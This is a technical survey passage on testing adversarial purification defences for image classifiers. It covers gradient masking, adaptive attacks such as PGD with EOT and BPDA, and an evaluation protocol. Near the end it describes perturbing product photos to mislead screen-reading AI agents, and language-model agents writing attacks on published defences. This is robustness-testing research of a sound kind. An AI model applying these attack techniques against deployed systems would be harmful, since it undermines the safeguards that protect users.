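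The main attacks on CMAP did not take gradients through its search. Zhang and colleagues took gradients through ordinary diffusion denoising instead, then tested the resulting images on CMAP. The table shows the results when they doubled the ℓ∞ budget under AutoAttack.

| Purifier | No attack | ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 | ℓ∞ ≤ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.3% | 64.9% | 21.4% |
| CMAP | 88.7% | 78.7% | 80.7% |

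Every change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so CMAP's true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The two-point increase is within the experiment's random variation, but a working attack should have become much stronger with the larger budget. PGD did become stronger, reducing accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 74.6% under the smaller budget.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack for CMAP, and it left CMAP with 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack adjusts latent codes so that the generated image stays close to the original but the classifier mislabels it. It then clips the image to the pixel budget, which can move it outside the generator's range. The loss also uses the classifier's output for this clipped image, not for the images that CMAP's search would return. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack was weaker than PGD with the borrowed gradients,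 leaving 47% accuracy compared with 39.9%.

CMAP may have some real robustness, since its search discards part of each input. But none of the attacks it was tested against followed gradients through the complete defence, so its high scores don't show how well it would withstand a white-box attacker.

### Do realistic reconstructions make attacks harder?

Learned image codecs can rebuild an image with less computation. The encoder compresses the picture into a small amount of data, and the decoder reconstructs it. Some codecs are trained only to stay close to the original, which tends to leave visible compression artefacts. Others are also trained to produce natural-looking output, so the decoder fills in plausible leaves or fur where the encoder has discarded the real texture.

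Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, asked whether this realism makes a codec harder to attack. One codec they tested, CRDR, has adjustable realism, so they could compare high and low settings of the same model. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images under 400 steps of white-box PGD.

| Realism | No attack | ℓ∞ ≤ 4/255 | ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 | ℓ∞ ≤ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
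| Low | 46.1% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| High | 62.0% | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |

Better accuracy on clean images explains only part of the advantage. At 4/255, the high setting kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the low setting only 17%. The codec is deterministic, so the attack doesn't have to average over random draws.

Another codec, Hyperprior, masks its gradients. Under the same attack, it kept 78.9% accuracy at 4/255 and still had 77.8% at 16/255. When Räber and colleagues replaced its gradients with random vectors, the results hardly changed, so the real gradients were useless to the attacker. They then trained a neural network to imitate Hyperprior and attacked it using the imitation's gradients, which is a form of BPDA. This cut Hyperprior's accuracy at 4/255 to 1.0%.

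CRDR's accuracy fell almost to zero as the attack budget grew, and substitute gradients weakened the attack. In a ten-step test at 4/255, the high-realism setting had 35.9% accuracy when the attack used true gradients, 47.6% when it used an imitation network and 56.4% when it used the identity approximation. Räber and colleagues also measured how unevenly the loss varies around an attacked image. The standard deviation was 0.33 with low realism and 0.32 with high realism, compared with 0.05 for the bare classifier. Both settings therefore seem to mask gradients to some extent, but more realism doesn't increase the masking.

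These checks support the claim that realism helps, but they are weaker evidence of how robust the codec is. Most of the experiments used only 10 PGD steps, and extending the attack to 400 steps cut the high-realism accuracy at 4/255 from 36.1% to 19.2%. Accuracy had nearly levelled off by then, having reached 19.9% after 200 steps. Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of 11 classifiers from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and it made all of them less accurate, much as DiffPure did with adversarially trained classifiers.

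### Training the purifier on attacks

Adversarial training usually changes the classifier. Li and colleagues left the classifier f fixed and trained only an autoencoder in front of it, in a defence they call AdvAE:

minimise over φ: E[ max over δ of L( f(AE_φ(x + δ)), y ) + λ · D( AE_φ(x), x ) ]

Here φ denotes the autoencoder's weights. The first term trains the autoencoder against white-box attacks on the whole system, and the second rewards faithful reconstruction of clean images.

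On MNIST, they set λ to 0 because accuracy on clean images was high enough without the second term. The objective then doesn't require the output to look like the input, or even like a digit. The autoencoder is in effect the first part of a deeper classifier, and the method is adversarial training restricted to that part.

The results are what one would expect from that description. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST test images under white-box attacks.

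| Defence | No attack | PGD, ℓ∞ ≤ 0.3 | C&W ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAE | 99.1% | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Adversarial training of the classifier | 99.5% | 97.2% | 93.0% |

AdvAE did far better than the denoiser HGD in the same experiments, but its robustness comes from the adversarial training. The separate purifier adds no robustness in this comparison. The test used the same 40-step PGD settings as the training, so a stronger attack could lower the 94.8% figure.

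The autoencoder has the practical benefit of being reusable. Li and colleagues report that an autoencoder trained with a single classifier also protects classifiers with other architectures, and that training it with several at once improves this protection. That could justify some loss of robustness for someone who has to protect many models and can't retrain them all.

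## How should a latent-space defence be tested?

When an attack on a purifier fails, either few adversarial examples exist or the attack could not find them. A good test therefore has to examine the attack as closely as the defence.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients, meaning gradients that are no use to an attacker. In a test of a purifier, they would look like this:

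- One gradient step through the purifier fools more images than 100 steps of PGD. A longer search should do at least as well, so it is probably getting stuck.
- Adversarial examples made on another classifier, or found only by sending queries, get past the purifier more often than examples made with the purifier's own gradients. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can.
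- Accuracy stays high even at an enormous budget. At ℓ∞ ≤ 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can average more than 10% on that image over ten equally common classes.
- Trying 100,000 or more random changes turns up adversarial examples where PGD found none. If the purifier is random, the tester should also run the unaltered image many times, because some errors happen by chance.
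- Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows. CMAP's accuracy under AutoAttack even rose slightly when its designers doubled the budget.

Defences that later failed had often shown these signs. Thermometer encoding, which rewrites each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones, had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack when combined with adversarial training. Examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, and BPDA later reduced it to 30%. Deep Bayes, the VAE-based classifier, kept its MNIST accuracy above 0% in its designers' tests, even at ℓ∞ ≤ 0.5.

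The absence of these signs is weak evidence that an attack's gradients are correct. In DiffPure's original evaluation, the white-box attack lowered accuracy more than the gradient-free attack SPSA, as a white-box attack should, even though its gradients were wrong.

### What two re-evaluations found

By 2020, nearly all designers of new defences tested them with an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

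Their main advice is to start with plain gradient descent through the whole defence and add complications only if that fails, because simple attacks are easier to debug. The loss also has to measure whether the attack succeeds. One defence they broke has a separate detector for each class and can classify by picking the detector with the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack that maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, but an attack can do that by raising every score equally, including the true class's, which leaves the label unchanged. The same mistake is possible with any classifier that picks the class whose generator best fits the input.

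Randomness caused further errors. Mixup Inference blends each input with other images and averages the classifier's outputs. Its designers ran several complete attacks separately and averaged the changes they produced, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step and got 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the classifier without the defence. They also attacked ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. BPDA alone left 35% accuracy, and averaging each gradient over 40 random deletions cut this to 15%. A version of ME-Net with adversarial training had 32% accuracy, less than the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone. The attack used in training was probably too weak to improve the model's robustness much.

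A similar study, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), re-tested nine defences that adapt to each input, mostly by running an iterative procedure such as optimisation. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 for five that alter the input before classifying it. The last column shows how much longer classification takes than with the classifier alone.

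| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| SOAP | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-Adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |

The last three defences start from classifiers that are already robust, and none of them adds any robustness. Anti-Adversary could not have, because it changes the image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already prefers, which almost never changes the label. The extra confidence flattens the loss, so attacks that rely on the loss get stuck. When Croce and colleagues attacked it with RayS, which uses only the predicted label, the defence made no difference.

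SOAP adjusts an image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two distorted copies of it. Croce and colleagues improved on the usual BPDA attack by averaging the classifier's gradients over SOAP's intermediate images as well as the final one. The most effective attack differed between defences, but each combined known techniques.

### Why AutoAttack is not enough

AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks for ordinary, deterministic classifiers. It gives reliable results for most adversarially trained networks, which is why many papers on purifiers use it too. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues warned against relying on existing attacks with their default settings, because these have only been tuned to existing defences.

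In their study of the purifier ADBM, Li and colleagues gave AutoAttack and PGD the same full gradients, averaged over 20 draws, and PGD was significantly stronger in every setting they tried. They suggest this is because AutoAttack adjusts its step size according to how the loss is changing. With a random purifier, the loss also changes because of the noise, which may make these adjustments unreliable.

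Lee and Kim found the same with ADP, a forerunner of DiffPure that adds noise to an image and then removes it in a few steps. ADP had 66.9% accuracy under BPDA, 59.5% under AutoAttack and 33.5% under PGD with averaged gradients. Croce and colleagues got 33.7% for the same defence with different attack settings, so this is probably close to the lowest accuracy that gradient attacks can achieve. The choice of attack mattered less with ℓ2 ≤ 0.5, where DiffPure had 81.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.5% under PGD.

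AutoAttack can also give misleading results when testers use it to make images on one model and try them on another, because by default it returns the original image whenever it fails. Croce and colleagues showed this with SODEF, which adds a stabilising layer to a robust classifier. Most of the supposedly attacked images were clean, and SODEF appeared to have 60.9% accuracy. When the attack returned its highest-loss image whether or not it had succeeded, accuracy was 52.2%.

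Lee and Kim recommend PGD with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), using gradients through the complete purifier. If memory runs out, they prefer gradients from a shortened version of the purifier to the adjoint method. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) notes that purifiers tend to look better under AutoAttack, and adversarially trained classifiers under PGD with EOT, so a fair comparison should use each defence's lowest accuracy under the two attacks. The RobustBench ranking avoids the problem by excluding randomised defences and those that optimise at test time, which leaves out most purifiers.

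### A protocol for a VAE purifier

Suppose a team has built a purifier from a VAE. The encoder gives a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the purifier draws a code μ(x) + σ(x)·ξ with fresh Gaussian noise ξ. The generator turns this code into an output, which a classifier f labels.

The defence's developers should begin with a claim that others could refute, such as "60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255, from one purification per image, against an attacker who knows everything except ξ". The claim should not limit the attacker's computing time. If the real system would allow retries, the claim should specify worst-case accuracy, and if it would take a vote, majority-vote accuracy. The developers should then fix every setting and publish the code and weights. Any later change to the defence should be tested with a new adaptive attack.

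The next step is to attack the purifier in three ways, always scoring the resulting images on the complete defence.

1. Attack end to end. Run PGD on the pixels with the gradient averaged over k noise draws, (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L( f(G(μ(x) + σ(x)·ξᵢ)), y ).
2. Attack the encoder alone. Choose real images xₜ from several other classes and minimise ‖μ(x′) − μ(xₜ)‖₂ within the budget.
3. Attack from the generator's range. Maximise L(f(G(z)), y) over codes z whose outputs lie within the budget. VAEs blur images, so there may be no such outputs. In that case, take a nearby output that fools the classifier, clip it to the budget and use it as a starting point for the end-to-end attack.

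The end-to-end attack should do at least as well as the others, since it uses the most information. If an attack that matches latent codes works better, the gradient through the generator or the classifier is probably unreliable. As further checks, a tester can also try adversarial images made against the bare classifier and a label-only attack such as RayS.

Before trusting the gradients, the team should check them against the defence's actual behaviour. With ξ held fixed, a random direction v and a small number h,

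( L(x + h·v) − L(x − h·v) ) / 2h ≈ vᵀ · ∇ₓL.

The left side needs only two runs of the purifier. This check would have caught the missing guidance gradients in attacks on MimicDiffusion.

A gradient can pass the check and still be useless. If the purifier rounds pixel values, both sides are usually zero for a small h, so they match. Repeating the check with a larger h, such as 0.2, shows whether the attack needs BPDA.

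The team then increases the number of attack steps, random restarts and noise draws until doubling any of them hardly changes the result. The right numbers depend on the purifier, so there is no standard setting.

Different attacks often succeed on different images, so the final score should count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, the combined accuracy is 60% when they succeed on the same images and 20% when they have no successes in common. If the defence uses a random purifier, the team should choose the best attack for each image using one set of noise draws and score it on new ones, so that lucky draws don't inflate the attack's success rate.

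Finally, the result needs an error margin. For accuracy p on n images, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p·(1 − p) / n ).

At 60% accuracy, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for 500 images and 12 points for 60 images. A comparison of two defences on the same images is more precise if testers resample the images many times and recalculate the difference in accuracy each time.

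### Running the attack for longer

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a November 2026 study of AI agents that read screens, shows how much these checks can matter. The agent has to choose a requested product from five on a web-shop page. The attacker tries to make it choose a wrong product by altering that product's photo by up to 64/255 per pixel value, which is a visible change.

One of the purifiers, DC-4, adds extra noise to the parts of the page that most activate the agent's vision network. Another, G@0.2, adds the same amount of noise everywhere. On 60 pages, accuracy with DC-4 was 87.5% against attackers who did not know about the purifier and 57.5% against an adaptive attack. With G@0.2, accuracy was 85.0% and 50.8%, respectively. The adaptive attack took 60 steps and used exact gradients through the purifier, averaged over two noise draws.

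The researchers then continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart. G@0.2's accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, while DC-4's fell from 97.5% to 95%. The 95% interval for G@0.2's loss runs from 2.5 to 30 points, so the attack had not reached its full strength after 60 steps, but 20 pages are too few to measure the extra loss precisely. Using eight noise draws per step instead of two made almost no difference.

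DC-4's smaller loss does not prove that its 57.5% is close to final. Both purifiers were far more accurate at the start of this check than in the main test, which took the worst of several attacks on each page. The check may have covered only one of those attacks, or pages that were unusually hard to attack. DC-4+, a variant with more noise outside the highlighted areas, had the best adaptive result (80.8%), but the published convergence check does not include it.

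The study also varied the budget on ten pages:

| Purifier | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 70% | 70% | 75% | 30% |
| G@0.2 | 80% | 80% | 75% | 35% |

The steep fall at 128/255 suggests that the gradients were of some use. On an ordinary classification task, 30% accuracy at such a large budget would be a warning sign, because the attacker could have turned every image grey. Here the attacker can change only one photo, and the right product stays on the page. Even a perfect copy of the right product's photo on the wrong card might leave the agent guessing between the two, so it is unclear how low a fully successful attack should push accuracy. The 30% figure is also imprecise, because with only ten pages its 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60%.

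### Exact gradients with limited memory

The attacks on DC-4 and G@0.2 computed exact gradients by checkpointing. Du and colleagues built their MEFA framework, published in May 2026, around the same method. In their tests, ordinary differentiation ran out of memory after 150 steps. MEFA's memory use stayed constant up to 1,500 steps, but each step took about twice as long.

MEFA separates finding adversarial images from scoring them. It saves the attacked images, purifies each one 50 more times and averages the classifier's outputs. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255. AutoPGD is the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, which adjusts its step size.

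| Attack | One purification | Average of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack, rerun | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| MEFA with AutoPGD | 45.7% | 42.8% |
| MEFA with PGD | 43.5% | 41.8% |

Averaging over the purifier's random draws raises accuracy against DiffAttack and lowers it against MEFA. This would be expected if many of DiffAttack's images fool the purifier on only a minority of draws, while MEFA's usually fool it on most. DiffAttack's published figure was 46.9%. Du and colleagues note that stopping at the first success can overstate an attack's strength. AutoPGD and PGD did about equally well here, so adjusting the step size does not necessarily make an attack on a random purifier ineffective.

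Du and colleagues also attacked the same 60 images three times. With one purification per image, DiffPure's accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%. Averaging 50 purifications narrowed the range to 55–58%. Extra purifications reduce the noise from the purifier's randomness, but they don't reduce the margin of error of about 12 points from using only 60 images.

MEFA's most dramatic result is for a purifier based on an energy-based model, a network U that assigns low values to natural-looking images. The purifier takes 1,500 small, noisy steps towards lower energy:

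x ← x − (η²/2) · ∇U(x) + η · noise

The defence's designers measured 54.9% accuracy under BPDA. MEFA, which uses exact gradients, reduced accuracy to 6.1%, but on a retrained model. The original network's activation function is made of straight segments, so ∇U is constant around almost every x, and a tiny change to x passes through each step unaltered. The exact derivative of each step is therefore the identity, which BPDA already uses, so computing it doesn't help the attacker. Du and colleagues replaced the activation function with a smooth one. The fairer comparison is on this smooth model, where accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under exact gradients. An attacker could also try a smooth activation function on the original model, using it only to compute gradients.

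Exact gradients are still slow to compute. An attack on DiffPure took 18 minutes per image, and a full experiment took nine days on the researchers' small graphics cards. A shortened purifier gave gradients in about 4 minutes per image, so it is sensible to use one to try out settings before a final test with exact gradients.

### Automated attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each needs tuning to its defence. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) automated part of the work with a program that searches combinations of known attack components. The program matched or beat AutoAttack on 24 defences, finding 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples for ten of them.

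A language-model agent can read the paper that describes a defence, study the code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 exercises from a self-study course, which are known defences rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the published defences. A stronger model broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the published defences (21%).

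The gap suggests that untidy research code caused much of the difficulty. Giving the models a paper that had already broken the defence did not significantly improve their results, so knowing the right attack was not enough. Some successes may also be against weakened defences, because the benchmark simplifies some of them and may use poor settings.

These results date from March 2025 and used models that are now several generations old, so they probably understate what agents can do today. The task suits automation because anyone can check an attack by running the defence on the images it produced. A team testing a new purifier could therefore add an agent to its list of attackers. If the agent finds images that keep fooling the purifier on fresh noise draws, they refute the claim that the purifier is robust, however the agent found them. If the agent fails, the team learns much less, particularly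 if the agent never got the code to work. Human experts have this trouble too. Those who built the benchmark selected 211 papers on defences with public code, but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' effort on each.
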